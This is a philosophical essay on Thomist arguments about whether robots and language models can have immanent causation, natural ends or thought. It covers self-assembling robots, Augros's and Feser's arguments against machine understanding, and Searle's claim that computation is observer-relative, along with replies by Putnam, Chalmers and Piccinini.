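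Whether the activity terminates in the agent depends on what the agent is. If the whole tetrahedron is one thing, then it changes itself by picking up a seventh link, and the activity terminates in the agent. If there are only seven bars held together by magnets, then one bar has pulled on another, which is transeunt causation. Settling the question therefore requires first knowing whether the robot is a single substance, which is the subject of the form premise.

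The attached link does differ from a plant's food, but only in degree. A vine makes sugar out of carbon dioxide and water, and the sugar becomes tissue. The seventh link is the same bar with the same motors before and after the robot picks it up, and it could crawl away if the robot dropped it. But organisms also take in some things almost unchanged. Much of the water that enters a vine's roots is still chemically water when it reaches the leaves. Thomists would say that the water is there only virtually, as part of the vine, but this again depends on the vine being one substance.

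"The Great Unifier" discusses a useful comparison, the lichen, which looks like a single organism but is a fungus living with algae or bacteria. Oderberg classes a lichen as a collective, partly because most such fungi and their partners can live apart, and partly because each partner reproduces in its own way. The first reason applies equally to robots made of Truss Links. But calling the robot a collective does not settle whether it has immanent causation, since Oderberg allows that ant colonies and bodily organs do. (He distinguishes organs from organisms because organs serve a larger whole, and colonies from organisms because a colony's unity is looser.) He could add that a colony consists of living ants, whereas a Truss Link was never alive. This is a fair difference, although the molecules in a cell were not alive before the cell took them in either.

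The robot falls furthest short of the requirement that the activity be for the robot's own sake. The researchers designed each change of shape to make the robot more capable, but they chose what counted as capable. Crawling faster down a carpeted ramp does not help a tetrahedral robot keep existing. Every link carries its own batteries, so the seventh link does not power the other six, which would have lasted as long without it. A vine's leaves, by contrast, feed the rest of the plant, which starves if it loses them.

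Future robots might maintain themselves more thoroughly. In *Robots eating other robots*, a report by Ars Technica, Wyder imagines them building a colony on the Moon. Their first objective would be to survive, because otherwise they could not build anything. He introduces the example by saying "We would give robots a purpose." He thus describes the robots' survival as a means to something that people want, as a Thomist would.

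But this part of the definition also does the most to prejudge the question. If an activity is for the robot's own sake, the robot has a good of its own and tends towards it, which is very close to having a natural end. It is therefore circular to argue that robots have no natural ends because they lack immanent causation, and that they lack immanent causation because nothing they do is for their own sake. Basl, in *Nothing good will come from giving up on aetiological accounts of teleology*, calls it a central dogma of environmental ethics that organisms have goods of their own and artifacts do not, and says that entities that are both organisms and artifacts should make philosophers re-examine it. He means the products of synthetic biology, which Thomists would count simply as organisms. Defenders of the causation premise need a way to tell whether a thing has a good of its own without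 assuming the answer.

### Whether transeunt causes can add up to immanent causation

In "Synthetic Life and the Bruteness of Immanent Causation" (2013), Oderberg argues that immanent causation is brute, meaning that nobody can assemble it out of transeunt causation. He would therefore not expect a better robot to have it.

His definition suggests why. If one part of a machine acts on a second, the second on a third, and the third on the first, the effects return to where they started, as they do in a thermostat, but each action still passes from one thing to another. Immanent causation also needs a single agent whose good the whole process serves, and adding more parts that act on one another would supply neither the agent nor the good. More complicated machinery would therefore only produce more transeunt causation.

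This reasoning is incomplete as it stands, because a whole can have a feature that none of its parts has and that does not come in degrees. No single straight fence panel encloses a field, and nor do nineteen if twenty are needed, but adding the twentieth does. So the fact that every step is transeunt does not show that the whole process is. Oderberg can hardly deny this, given what he says about digestion. His stronger point concerns the agent and its good, because it is much clearer how panels add up to an enclosure than how pushes and pulls add up to something's being good for someone. A critic will dispute whether this explanatory gap is permanent or only reflects what we have not yet explained.

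Laboratory biology has not settled the question. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a chemically synthesised genome into a bacterium, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control. The recipient cell was already alive, so the team altered a living thing rather than assembling one. If someone did build a living cell from purified molecules, a Thomist who accepts what Aquinas says about bread could reply that the researchers had arranged the conditions in which a new substance came to be. This reply is consistent, but it means that even building a living cell would not count against the bruteness thesis, which is a claim about what life consists in and is hard to test by experiment.

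### Self-directed powers without substantial forms

Matthew Tugby, a philosopher at Durham University, accepts much of Oderberg's account of organisms but thinks it can do without substantial forms. He starts from the theory that properties are powers. Solubility is the power to dissolve, and it would not be solubility if it were a power to do something else. A power is already directed towards what it does, so Tugby thinks powers alone may be enough for natural ends. Organisms would then be the things with self-directed powers, which act on their possessor for its own sake. Tugby notes that Oderberg himself, in a 2008 paper, says his distinction between organic and inorganic teleology does not presuppose Aristotelian essences.

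If Tugby is right, showing that a robot has only an accidental form would not show that it lacks self-directed powers. He leaves open the possibility of living machines. He thinks it would be hasty to require that an organism's powers come from natural selection, because living things could be designed, and he mentions artificially intelligent agents as a possible case. Present-day Truss Links would not qualify, for the reasons already given, but on this view their successors could not be ruled out merely because they were machines.

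The main difficulty Tugby raises is how to exclude nonliving things. In the water cycle, water evaporates, condenses into clouds and falls as rain, and each stage keeps the others going. After a drought the cycle returns to its usual rhythm, which looks rather like repair. Oderberg answers that the water cycle does not flourish, because nothing is good for evaporation. Tugby replies that if we can understand flourishing only by already knowing what a living thing is, it cannot explain what makes something alive. If we can understand it independently, he sees no reason to deny that a water cycle that is running well is flourishing.

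Tugby considers several solutions. One is to define flourishing as doing what a thing ought to do by its nature. But on E. J. Lowe's theory of natural laws, which Tugby takes as his model, salt also ought to dissolve in water, so the definition would apply to salt too. Another is to say that exercising its self-maintaining powers has a value for an organism that we cannot explain in other terms and that makes moral demands on us. Most people feel that they should not stop a horse from eating grass, but nobody feels that way about a rock. Tugby suggests investigating this proposal but does not endorse it. It would do little to settle a dispute about robots, because two people who disagreed about whether a robot's repairs to itself had this kind of value would have nothing further to appeal to.

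Tugby finally suggests that there may be no sharp boundary. Organisms might have powers that resemble one another without sharing any single feature, and sophisticated robots might have powers that are similar but not quite similar enough. Oderberg seems to accept some kind of gradation. A commenter on Feser's blog (2016) quotes Oderberg asking why we should not expect one, from a "thin, attenuated" functionality in lifeless things to the rich purposiveness of living ones. Such a gradation is compatible with a sharp boundary where immanent causation begins, but anyone who accepts both has to explain why the boundary falls there.

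### Parts that maintain one another

Philosophers of biology have offered a more precise account of what an organism does for itself. In *Biological Autonomy* (2015), Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio begin with the *constraint*, something that channels a process without being used up while it happens. An enzyme does this for a chemical reaction, and the vessels in a vine's stem do it for the flow of sap. Constraints eventually wear out, and something has to rebuild them.

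A system has *closure of constraints* when its constraints depend on one another for their existence. The vine's vessels carry water to the leaves, the leaves use it to make sugar, and the vine uses the sugar to build more vessels. Moreno and Mossio use closure to explain functions. Carrying water is the vessels' function because it helps maintain the system that maintains them.

This gives "for its own sake" a checkable meaning and excludes most of the awkward cases. A thermostat helps to control a room's temperature, but the warm room does not make thermostats. The water cycle fails the test because it does not produce the hills and sunlight that channel the water. The Truss Link robot clearly fails because its motors and magnets do not make each other. Someone at Columbia built all the links, and taking the robot apart would not damage them.

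This robot fails because of how it is organised, however, and Moreno and Mossio's account does not exclude things that are made of metal or designed. If a group of robots mined and smelted ore and built the motors and batteries that kept them all going, their parts might depend on one another as a vine's do. Wyder and colleagues hope for a "self-sustaining robot ecology", but under their second condition the robots are given finished parts, so even a perfect example of robot metabolism might not have closure. According to Tugby, the environmental philosopher John Nolt thinks that robots might come to have self-maintaining functions, but Nolt requires only that such functions promote a thing's survival, which is much easier to satisfy than closure.

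A Thomist could accept everything Moreno and Mossio say about vines and add that their account describes the activity of a living substance without explaining why the vine is one substance. Someone who thinks that acting for one's own sake is nothing more than closure will see no need to add this. If that person is right, immanent causation is not brute, and the causation premise is true of the machines people have built so far but maybe not of every possible machine.

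### Natural ends without life

Even if no machine could ever exercise immanent causation, it would not follow that machines have no natural ends. On the Thomist view, water has natural ends but does not exercise immanent causation. Water tends by nature to flow downhill and to dissolve salt. When it dissolves salt, it acts on something else and does not benefit from doing so. Aquinas places lifeless bodies at the bottom of his ranking for this reason, but he does not deny that they have tendencies. Oderberg (2017), in *Finality revived*, defends "universal action for an end", which includes the action of lifeless things.

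The vine has immanent causation and natural ends. Water and the robot both lack immanent causation, yet Thomists say that water has natural ends and that the robot, as a robot, has none, so the lack of immanent causation cannot explain why they treat the two differently. It shows at most that the robot is not alive and so lacks the ends that only living things have, such as their own growth and health.

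The obvious way to complete the argument is to say that water is a substance and the robot is not. Water dissolves salt because of what water is. The magnets in a Truss Link also attract one another by nature, but nothing in their nature directs them to form a tetrahedron or walk with a stick. This answer is reasonable, and it depends entirely on the form premise.

The water cycle complicates even this answer, because it consists of seas, clouds and rivers rather than a single substance. Yet Feser counts it among the natural processes that have ends, and Oderberg says that its stages have functions. Tugby quotes Oderberg's definition of such a function, which requires only that one lifeless thing contribute causally to something in a stable, systematic and lifeless process. As worded, this would cover the metal strip in a thermostat. Oderberg could exclude the thermostat by requiring that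 the process arise from the natural tendencies of the things involved, as rain arises from those of water and warm air. Steel and brass have no natural tendency to regulate the temperature of a room.

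## A language model's answer and the claim that thinking stays in the thinker

Thomists hold that thinking, like growth, is immanent, and Michael Augros relies on this to argue that no machine could think. If he is right, even a robot that fed and repaired itself would not think, as long as it was still a machine.

### Acts that remain in the agent

Aquinas makes this point while asking whether God is alive, in the same question of the *Summa Theologiae* that treats life as self-movement. He considers the objection that God is not alive, because living things move themselves and God does not move at all. He answers by distinguishing two kinds of action. Some, such as heating and cutting, pass to something outside the agent and perfect the thing heated or cut. Others, such as understanding, sensing and willing, remain in the agent and perfect the agent. A cook who slices a loaf changes the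 loaf, but her seeing it stays in her and does nothing to the loaf.

The distinction comes from the ninth book of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, where he illustrates it with verb tenses. Someone building a house has not yet built it, but someone seeing a house has already seen it. Building aims at a result and stops once the result exists, whereas seeing is complete at every moment and can go on for as long as the viewer likes.

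Understanding is therefore immanent in a different way from growth. A plant changes as it grows, since it gains new leaves. Aquinas says that understanding is a movement only in an extended sense, because movement in the strict sense belongs to something still incomplete. He needs this point because he thinks that God understands without ever changing. The distinction also means that a machine could change itself constantly without understanding anything, so self-modification is weak evidence that a machine thinks.

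Thinking can still have causes and effects outside the thinker. Light from the loaf has to reach the cook's eyes, and if she says the bread is stale, her voice moves the air. Aquinas is concerned with the act of seeing or judging, not its causes or effects. Augros makes the same distinction when he tells the National Catholic Register that AI produces the effects of understanding but does not even simulate the acts.

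### Augros's argument from separate parts

In *AI*, a list of lessons from the second episode of *The Mind and the Machine*, Augros (2026) argues that no AI product could ever think, understand or perceive. He admits this is not obvious, since AI imitates human conversation so well and artificial neural networks copy some general features of the brain. He also points out that conversational systems don't have to work the way today's language models do, so his argument must apply to machines in general, not just to programs that predict words.

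The summary in *Our Coming AI Dominion* suggests the following steps:

1. The parts of a machine lie outside one another, so all activity in a machine consists of one part acting on another.
2. An act of knowing is not an action of one thing on another, because it remains in the knower.
3. An act can remain in a knower only if the knower is truly one being, and a machine is not.
4. Therefore no machine knows anything.

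The reason for the third step is that an act that stays in its agent needs a single agent to stay in. If there were seeing in a heap of sand, either one grain would be doing it or each grain would be doing some of its own, and in neither case would the heap see anything. Augros needs only the claim that thought requires unity. Unity is not enough for thought, since Thomists regard water as a substance and nobody believes that water thinks.

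He does not deny that machines are useful to people who think. According to Thomas Aquinas College, the last episode presents AI as an instrument and extension of human intelligence.

### How a language model produces one word

Augros describes ChatGPT as a "glorified autocomplete" that calculates the most probable next word and adds it to the input. He says it represents words as *vectors*, or lists of numbers, and that the relationships between vectors mirror those between words. This is broadly right, and the details help test the first step of his argument.

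Suppose a user types "A vine climbs towards the". Software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The network then passes the vectors through a series of layers, often dozens. In each layer, an operation called *attention* combines information from different positions in the text. The chip scores each earlier position for its relevance to the current one, and positions with higher scores contribute more. As a result, the vector for "the" includes information from "vine" and "climbs". Another operation then transforms the vector at each position separately.

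After the last layer, the network uses the final vector to score every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the only candidates were "light", "sun" and "wall", with scores of 4, 3 and 2, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A routine then chooses a token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, so it doesn't always choose the most probable one. If it chooses "light", the software adds that word to the text and runs the network again to get the next token. To save time, the software usually keeps some of the numbers calculated for earlier positions.

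Augros says that ChatGPT assigns its vectors by using statistics about how often words occur near each other, which better describes some older methods. A modern network learns its vectors along with its other weights, through training that reduces its errors in predicting the next token. Developers then usually train it further by rewarding good answers, so "autocomplete" describes how the network produces an answer better than it describes the training that shaped the answer. These corrections don't weaken his argument, because it has to cover machines that work in other ways too.

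### Whether the feedback is action on itself

Each step in the hardware consists of one component acting on another, although the network looks like a machine acting on itself because its output becomes part of its next input. The processor sends a signal that changes the charge in some memory cells, and those cells later send signals back to the processor. The stored text and the numbers that the software has kept from earlier steps change during the conversation, but the weights normally stay the same.

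An operator could calculate the word "light" on a computer in Dublin and send the text to Oregon, where a second computer with a copy of the same weights would calculate the next word. The answer could be exactly the same as if one computer had calculated every word. But a cook who has started looking at a loaf cannot hand over her seeing for somebody else to finish. She can describe the loaf to a friend, but if the friend then looks at it, the friend performs a second act of seeing.

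The operator could also replace "light" with "piano" before the next step, and the network would continue from "piano". This makes the feedback seem more like using a document than grasping one's own thought. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) complicates the comparison. Lindsey put out-of-place words into the answers of models made by the AI company Anthropic and asked the models whether they had meant to say them. The models usually answered no. When he also planted a representation of the word in a model's earlier internal activity, the model more often answered yes. Later steps can therefore draw on traces of earlier calculations as well as the visible text, though those traces are still stored numbers that one operation writes and another uses.

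A critic may say that the agent is the running program, not any particular computer. The program continues when the work moves from Dublin to Oregon, so its output returns to the same agent that produced it. This view fits the example and the way engineers often talk. But a Thomist will reply that if a running program is a pattern of activity that can occur in any suitable set of chips, it is an accidental form of the chips rather than a being that could have thoughts. The critic needs a reason to think otherwise beyond the fact that the program's output returns to it.

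Feedback is probably the wrong place to look for an immanent act, since a thermostat has feedback and does not think, and a model can answer a yes-or-no question with one word and no feedback. If the model understands the question, it presumably does so during the calculation that produces the word. Aristotle's test does not rule this out just because the calculation, like building a house, proceeds by steps towards a result that doesn't exist until the end. A complete act can depend on a process that has steps. A person sees a face, for example, even though the brain takes a fraction of a second to process light from the eye before the person recognises it.

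### Neurons also act on one another

When a neuron fires, it typically releases chemicals into a narrow gap between it and the next neuron. The chemicals attach to the next neuron and change its voltage, which makes that neuron more or less likely to fire. One part of the brain is acting on another, as clearly as one part of a computer acts on another. If such activity cannot amount to thinking, it seems that brains cannot think either.

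Thomists reply that the neurons belong to one substance. Strictly speaking, it is the cook who sees a loaf, by means of her eyes and brain, and not her neurons or her brain. Her neurons exist in her only virtually, so when one acts on another, the whole process occurs within a single agent, as digestion does on Oderberg's account.

This reply changes what the first step of the argument can mean. If two parts are "outside one another" just because they are in different places, the description fits a dog's brain as well as a computer. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accepted something like this consequence. In the *Monadology* (1714), he imagined enlarging a machine that perceives until someone could walk into it as if into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to a simple substance, one without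 parts. Thomists cannot agree, because they hold that a dog perceives through bodily organs, which have parts. *Our Coming AI Dominion* calls organisms "simple unities", but a Thomist can't mean by this that they have no parts.

So "outside one another" has to mean that the parts do not belong to one substance. The first step is then the same as the form premise, that a machine has only an accidental form. If a computer were a single substance, signals between its transistors would be as internal to it as signals between neurons are to the cook. The claim that thinking stays in the thinker still explains why a thing that lacked unity would also lack thoughts, but it gives no separate reason to believe that computers lack unity.

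Human beings might have evidence of their own unity that does not come from a general theory of form. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle points out that we can tell white from sweet. He says a single thing must be aware of both, because if you perceived the white and I perceived the sweet, that alone wouldn't let either of us compare them. The argument is persuasive about ourselves because we know that we make such comparisons. It doesn't settle whether a language model has this unity. A defender of the model can say that it compares white with sweet and so must be unified, while Augros can say that it isn't unified and so only produces sentences about the comparison.

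The philosopher Michael Pakaluk (2026) says in *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence* that AI predicts the speech of people who understand, and that it differs from natural intelligence because it cannot genuinely contradict itself. Language models often appear to contradict themselves. One may recommend a medicine in one conversation and warn against it in another. A person who did this would have a problem because one mind would hold both opinions. But separate runs of the same network may share nothing except their weights, so it is hard to identify a single thinker who believes both answers. The contrast is weaker within one conversation, where a model can compare a new answer with an earlier one and correct it.

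### A workspace inside the model

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in language models. The term "workspace" recalls *global workspace theory*, an account of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, most of them unconscious. A person becomes conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available to those processes. Someone who is conscious of a fire alarm can therefore name the sound, remember it later and decide to leave the building.

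A comparable structure in a language model could show that the model does more than pass information through a series of isolated steps. If one internal representation can affect what the model says, how it solves a problem and how it reports on the solution, the model is integrated to an important degree. A *functionalist*, who thinks that having a mind means being organised in the right way, might take this as evidence of thought.

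A workspace could not show that the model is one substance. An office noticeboard also makes a message available to many people, but the people remain separate. In a computer, the noticeboard is a set of stored numbers that some operations write and others use. A Thomist who thinks the chips have only an accidental form will regard the workspace as a more intricate arrangement of the same components.

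Split-brain patients give another reason to separate the two kinds of unity. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the halves of the brain. If an experimenter briefly shows such a patient the word "key" on the left side of his visual field, he may say that he saw nothing, while his left hand picks out a key from a group of objects. The information has reached some processes in his brain but not those that control speech. On the Thomist view, he is still one organism and one substance.

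A single substance can therefore lack the integration that a workspace would provide. This supports the Thomist refusal to infer a substance from a workspace, but it is also awkward for Augros, who connects knowing with the unity of the knower. This patient is one substance, yet it is hard to say whether the patient knows which word was on the screen.

### Feser on simulation and meaning

Feser reached the same conclusion about AI with a different argument in February 2026, when he replied to an article in *Nature*, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" In it, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks claim that it clearly does. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They require breadth across fields such as mathematics and language, and strong performance within each. They also hold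 that intelligence is a functional property, which different materials can realise.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that this definition is circular if a "cognitive" task just means one that requires intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because it doesn't distinguish intelligence from mimicry, just as "yellow metal" doesn't distinguish gold from pyrite. He says skills in mathematics and language follow from intelligence but are not its essence, in the way that clearness follows from what water is but is also found in other liquids. For Feser, the essence of intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

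Feser bases his positive argument on how computers work. Borrowing terms from Searle, he says that algorithms are sensitive to the *syntax* of symbols, meaning their physical properties, and not to their *semantics*, or meaning. The letters of the word "love" usually express the concept of love, so a program that tracks patterns of letters can produce sentences that a person might write. When the letters don't express that concept, the program may make a mistake. Feser accepts that more data or a better algorithm might prevent the mistake, but he thinks this would only make the simulation more convincing.

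Feser compares AI to the stage magic of Penn and Teller. Nobody needs to weigh the evidence for and against their having real magical powers, because their methods are sleight of hand and illusion, which could never produce real magic, however good the show. He thinks it equally clear that computers, given their methods, only simulate intelligence. He therefore denies that his view and the *Nature* paper's are rival explanations of the same evidence.

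The comparison assumes too much, because real magic by definition does not work by ordinary physical means, while whether intelligence can is disputed. Neurons respond to chemicals and voltages, not to the meaning of the messages they carry. If responding only to physical properties rules out understanding, then a brain doesn't understand anything either, and human understanding must depend on something more. Feser thinks it does, because he holds that the intellect is immaterial, and he refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls* for a fuller treatment. His argument may succeed with that support, but it then needs a premise about the intellect that Augros's argument from unity does not.

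A commenter on the post raised a similar difficulty. People learning a language have access only to physical things, such as sounds and other people's behaviour, so an account of meaning should explain how they get beyond them. Another commenter appealed to the difference between substantial and accidental forms. That distinction would connect the post with Feser's earlier writing on artifacts, but Feser doesn't use it in the post.

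Feser also gives weight to the fact that engineers design computers to mimic intelligence, but their intention can't settle the question on its own. If a forger tried to make imitation gold and accidentally made a metal with gold's atomic structure, he would have made gold. Feser's better point is about the engineers' methods, and he says it applies to machine learning as much as to older programs.

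### Lazzari on abstraction

In *Does AI Have a Soul?*, Edmund Lazzari discusses LaMDA, a Google language model that a company engineer declared sentient in 2022, and examines language models in terms of abstraction and predication. In Thomist usage, *abstraction* is the act by which the intellect draws a universal concept from particular experiences. A child who has met several dogs can come to understand what a dog is in general. She then applies, or *predicates*, that concept when she says that an unfamiliar terrier is a dog.

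A language model has something that works partly like a concept. It starts from the same vector for "dog" whether the sentence is about a terrier or a wolfhound, and it can apply the word correctly to a breed that a user has just invented. A Thomist can reply that the vector is a particular list of numbers in a particular computer's memory, whereas the concept applies to every possible dog. But a pattern of activity in a human brain is just as particular, so the reply is only as strong as the argument that the intellect is immaterial.

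It would also exclude less than Augros wants, since he says that no AI product could even perceive. On the Thomist view, dogs cannot form universal concepts, but they can see and smell. If a robot with a camera failed to abstract, it would lack an intellect, but it might still see. Feser's post is about intelligence and does not settle this either. Thomists hold that seeing is the act of a bodily organ, so Augros cannot deny that a robot can see just because it is material. He has to show that its camera is not an organ of any single being.

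## Searle's wall and whether computation depends on an observer

The premise that what a machine computes is observer-relative comes from John Searle, who was not a Thomist and was writing mainly about brains.

### Why Searle thinks people assign computation

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in 1990, attacked what he called cognitivism, the view that the brain is a digital computer. Many people took this to be a plain factual question, like whether the heart is a pump. He was puzzled about what sort of fact could make the answer yes. His argument has four main steps:

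1. Computation is the manipulation of symbols, such as 0s and 1s, according to rules.
2. Being a symbol is not a physical property.
3. Therefore people do not discover computation in a physical system but assign it to the system.
4. Therefore nobody could discover that the brain, or anything else, is a digital computer by its own nature.

The first step comes from Alan Turing's definition of a computing machine, which reads and rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape. As Searle points out, someone who opens a home computer is unlikely to find any 0s or 1s inside. The computer contains voltages, and engineers let one range count as 0 and another as 1. They could have used water pipes or cogs instead, and the philosopher Ned Block described a logic gate worked by cats, mice and cheese.

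For the second step, Searle contrasts symbols with mass and gravity, which don't depend on what anyone thinks. He compares computers to chairs. An explorer might find a rock shaped exactly like a chair, but the rock would not function as a chair until somebody sat on it or at least regarded it as a seat. Similarly, a scientist might find a series of events in the brain with the same structure as a running program. Searle accepts that the pattern would be real but denies that it alone would make the events a computation.

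Searle makes an exception for people. Someone who does long division on paper consciously follows the rules, and this explains what she writes, so her computing does not depend on an outside observer. He thinks a laptop lacks this conscious rule-following.

This later argument goes further than Searle's better-known thought experiment, the Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a program for answering questions in Chinese. The Chinese Room is meant to show that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding what they mean. In the later argument, Searle denies that the machine contains symbols at all, except relative to the people who use it.

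Searle expected defenders of cognitivism to reply by breaking computations into simpler ones. A machine that multiplies six by eight might add six to itself seven times. To do the adding, it might convert the numbers to binary, and the conversion might only involve changing 0s to 1s and back. On this reply, the changes between 0 and 1 are real even if the multiplication depends on an observer. Searle answered that the changes in voltage are real, but that an observer assigns the 0s and 1s to them just as an observer assigns the multiplication.

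Searle also holds that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware that runs it. When we say that a key produced a certain result because the computer was running a particular text editor, he thinks we are referring to the hardware and to the intentions of the people who programmed it. This is very close to Feser's claim that a computer's powers reduce to those of its parts together with somebody's purposes, although Searle's argument does not rely on a doctrine of forms.

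### Putnam's construction

Searle also claims that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules matches the structure of the program. He adds that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle did not work out the match in detail, but Hilary Putnam had given a method for constructing such matches in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Putnam had once championed the view that mental states are like the states of a computer program, but by then he was arguing against it. He claimed to prove that every ordinary open system, meaning anything that its surroundings affect, realises every *finite automaton*. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for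 moving between them.

A simple automaton has two states, on and off, and switches between them every minute. If it is off at 12:00, it is on at 12:01, off at 12:02 and on at 12:03. The wall's molecules are always moving, and it receives heat and other influences from outside, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can call its states at those four times w0, w1, w2 and w3. If "off" means being in w0 or w2, and "on" means being in w1 or w3, the wall is off, on, off and on at the same times as the automaton. Physical laws take the wall from each state to the next, so the sequence isn't a mere coincidence. The same method works for any automaton of this kind and any stretch of time, as long as somebody draws up a suitable list of which wall states count as which automaton states.

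Most people think the construction proves too much, because if everything computes everything, we learn nothing about a brain or a laptop by saying that it computes.

### Other possible inputs

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a mapping has to cover what a system would do in other circumstances, as well as what it actually does. This is easiest to see with an automaton that takes an input. Suppose a switch changes state when someone presses its button, and otherwise stays as it was. Someone presses the button at 12:01, 12:02 and 12:04, but not at 12:03.

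| Time | Button | Switch | Wall | Switch if nobody had pressed at 12:02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | not pressed | off | w0 | off |
| 12:01 | pressed | on | w1 | on |
| 12:02 | pressed | off | w2 | on |
| 12:03 | not pressed | off | w3 | on |
| 12:04 | pressed | on | w4 | off |

Putnam's method still produces a mapping for what actually happened. "Off" now means w0, w2 or w3, and "on" means w1 or w4. But if nobody had pressed the button at 12:02, the switch would have stayed on, and each of its later states would also have been reversed. Nothing connects the button to the wall, so the wall would have gone through w2, w3 and w4 anyway, and the mapping would have been wrong all three times. A real switch would have been right, because its wiring makes its next state depend on the button.

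Putting the button on the wall would not be enough, because a press would disturb the molecules and leave the wall in a new state for which the mapping has no label. But someone could add labels for every possible series of presses, and Chalmers conceded that an object with a reliable clock and a lasting record of its inputs could meet the demand when the automaton's states have no internal structure. He therefore required more structure. A computer's overall state consists of the states of many separate memory cells, so the mapping has to match each cell with its own part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the program requires. Very few objects, and no walls, meet this condition for any given complicated program.

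Chalmers accepted that nearly everything, including a wall, implements some trivial computation. He considered this harmless because it does not follow that a wall implements WordStar.

Jack Copeland reached a similar verdict in *What Is Computation?* (1996) by asking where the labels come from. Suppose I want to use a wall to multiply 47 by 83. I can label one of its later states "3,901" only if I have already found the answer some other way. Copeland thought that an honest labelling could not be made up after the event and had to hold for cases that didn't arise. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini developed a related idea in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), which requires the physical process, rather than the mapping, to do the computational work.

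I think these replies defeat the wall argument. Searle himself had said that a tighter definition of computation, one requiring causal relations among a program's states, for example, would probably block the result that everything runs every program. He agreed that engineers had good reason to want such requirements, but he thought they did not affect his main point.

### A gate with two descriptions

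In a conference paper on Searle, Preston separates the claim that everything computes from the claim that computation is relative to an observer. The distinction matters because someone could reject the first claim and accept the second.

A gate might have two inputs and one output, each at either 4 volts or 7 volts. The output is at 7 volts when both inputs are, and at 4 volts otherwise. If 7 volts stands for 1 and 4 volts for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and engineers would call this an AND gate. If 7 volts stands for 0 and 4 volts for 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, and engineers would call it an OR gate. Both descriptions hold for every possible input, and neither requires anyone to know the answer in advance, so both pass the tests that the wall failed.

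A reader of Feser's 2017 announcement of his paper made the best case that computation does not depend on an observer. The reader argued that a robot's movements depend on the voltages in its memory and not on the path of each atom. We can learn this from causes and effects alone, without asking what anybody meant the voltages to represent. The reader saw no reason not to call the process computation.

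People can give a room's temperature as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody infers that warmth is a matter of convention. A logic gate's pattern of inputs and outputs is likewise a fact about the gate, whatever digits we use for it. But Searle can answer that this pattern is what he means by an electronic circuit, and that calling it a computation adds the digits. Much of the disagreement is about whether "computation" names the pattern alone or the pattern with digits assigned to it. The gate by itself does not settle whether it is handling 1s or 0s, let alone whether those digits represent wages or the walls of a living room.

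Searle sometimes makes the dispute harder by using "intrinsic to physics" in more than one sense. It can mean that physicists can define something in their own terms, that the physical facts fix it, or that it is real. A feature might meet the last condition but not the first. Vines, for example, are real, but physicists have no definition of them. Endicott (1996) examined Searle's arguments in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* and found none persuasive. White, who quotes Endicott's verdict, thinks Searle's claims about observers have divided philosophers much as the Chinese Room did.

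Erden, in *Models, maps and metaphors*, draws on Immanuel Kant to defend Searle, arguing that applying any concept to an object requires an observer. If that is why computation is observer-relative, then being a vine seems to be observer-relative too. This defence would therefore be of little use to a Thomist, who needs a difference between laptops and vines.

### Calculators that make mistakes

In *Physical Computation* (2015), Piccinini sets out at length his own account of computers as a kind of mechanism. A computer, like a pump, has parts organised so that it can do something. Unlike a pump, it has the function of turning some states into others according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. A wall has no such function, so on this account it does not compute.

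This explains how a calculator can make a mistake. If it shows 2 + 2 = 5 because of a damaged circuit, it has failed to do what it is for, whereas nothing the wall does could count as such a failure.

Piccinini therefore needs an account of functions. He says that a part of an organism has a function if it makes a stable contribution to a goal of organisms, such as survival. Artifacts similarly get their functions by contributing to the goals of the organisms that make or use them. So it is a fact that a calculator adds, and people can be wrong about it, but adding is its function because adding is useful to us.

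A Thomist could accept this about calculators. It may even suit him better than Searle's version, since he doesn't have to say that a laptop computes only in the sense that someone can interpret it as computing. Money is observer-relative too, yet someone who thinks a ten-pound note is worth fifty pounds is mistaken.

Paul Schweizer, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, draws the opposite lesson from mistakes. In *Computation in Physical Systems* (2019), he argues that when we describe a physical system as computing, we hold it to a standard we chose for our own purposes. The damaged calculator obeys the laws of physics just as a working one does. It has gone wrong only by our standard, because we wanted it to do sums. Schweizer allows very liberal mappings, and regards the extra conditions that others impose as ways of picking out the computations useful to us. On his view, there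 is no deep fact about which systems really compute.

This is the strongest recent support for the computation premise, but Schweizer's reasoning also applies to living things. A failing heart obeys the laws of physics too. If that shows the calculator's mistake is a mistake only by our standards, it should show the same about heart failure. Thomists think a heart has a natural end and that heart failure is a real failure whatever anybody wants, so they have to explain why the standard for a heart comes from the animal when the standard for a calculator comes from us. They can explain this by saying that the heart belongs to a substance and the calculator is an arrangement of parts.

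### Feser's defence of Searle, and its limit

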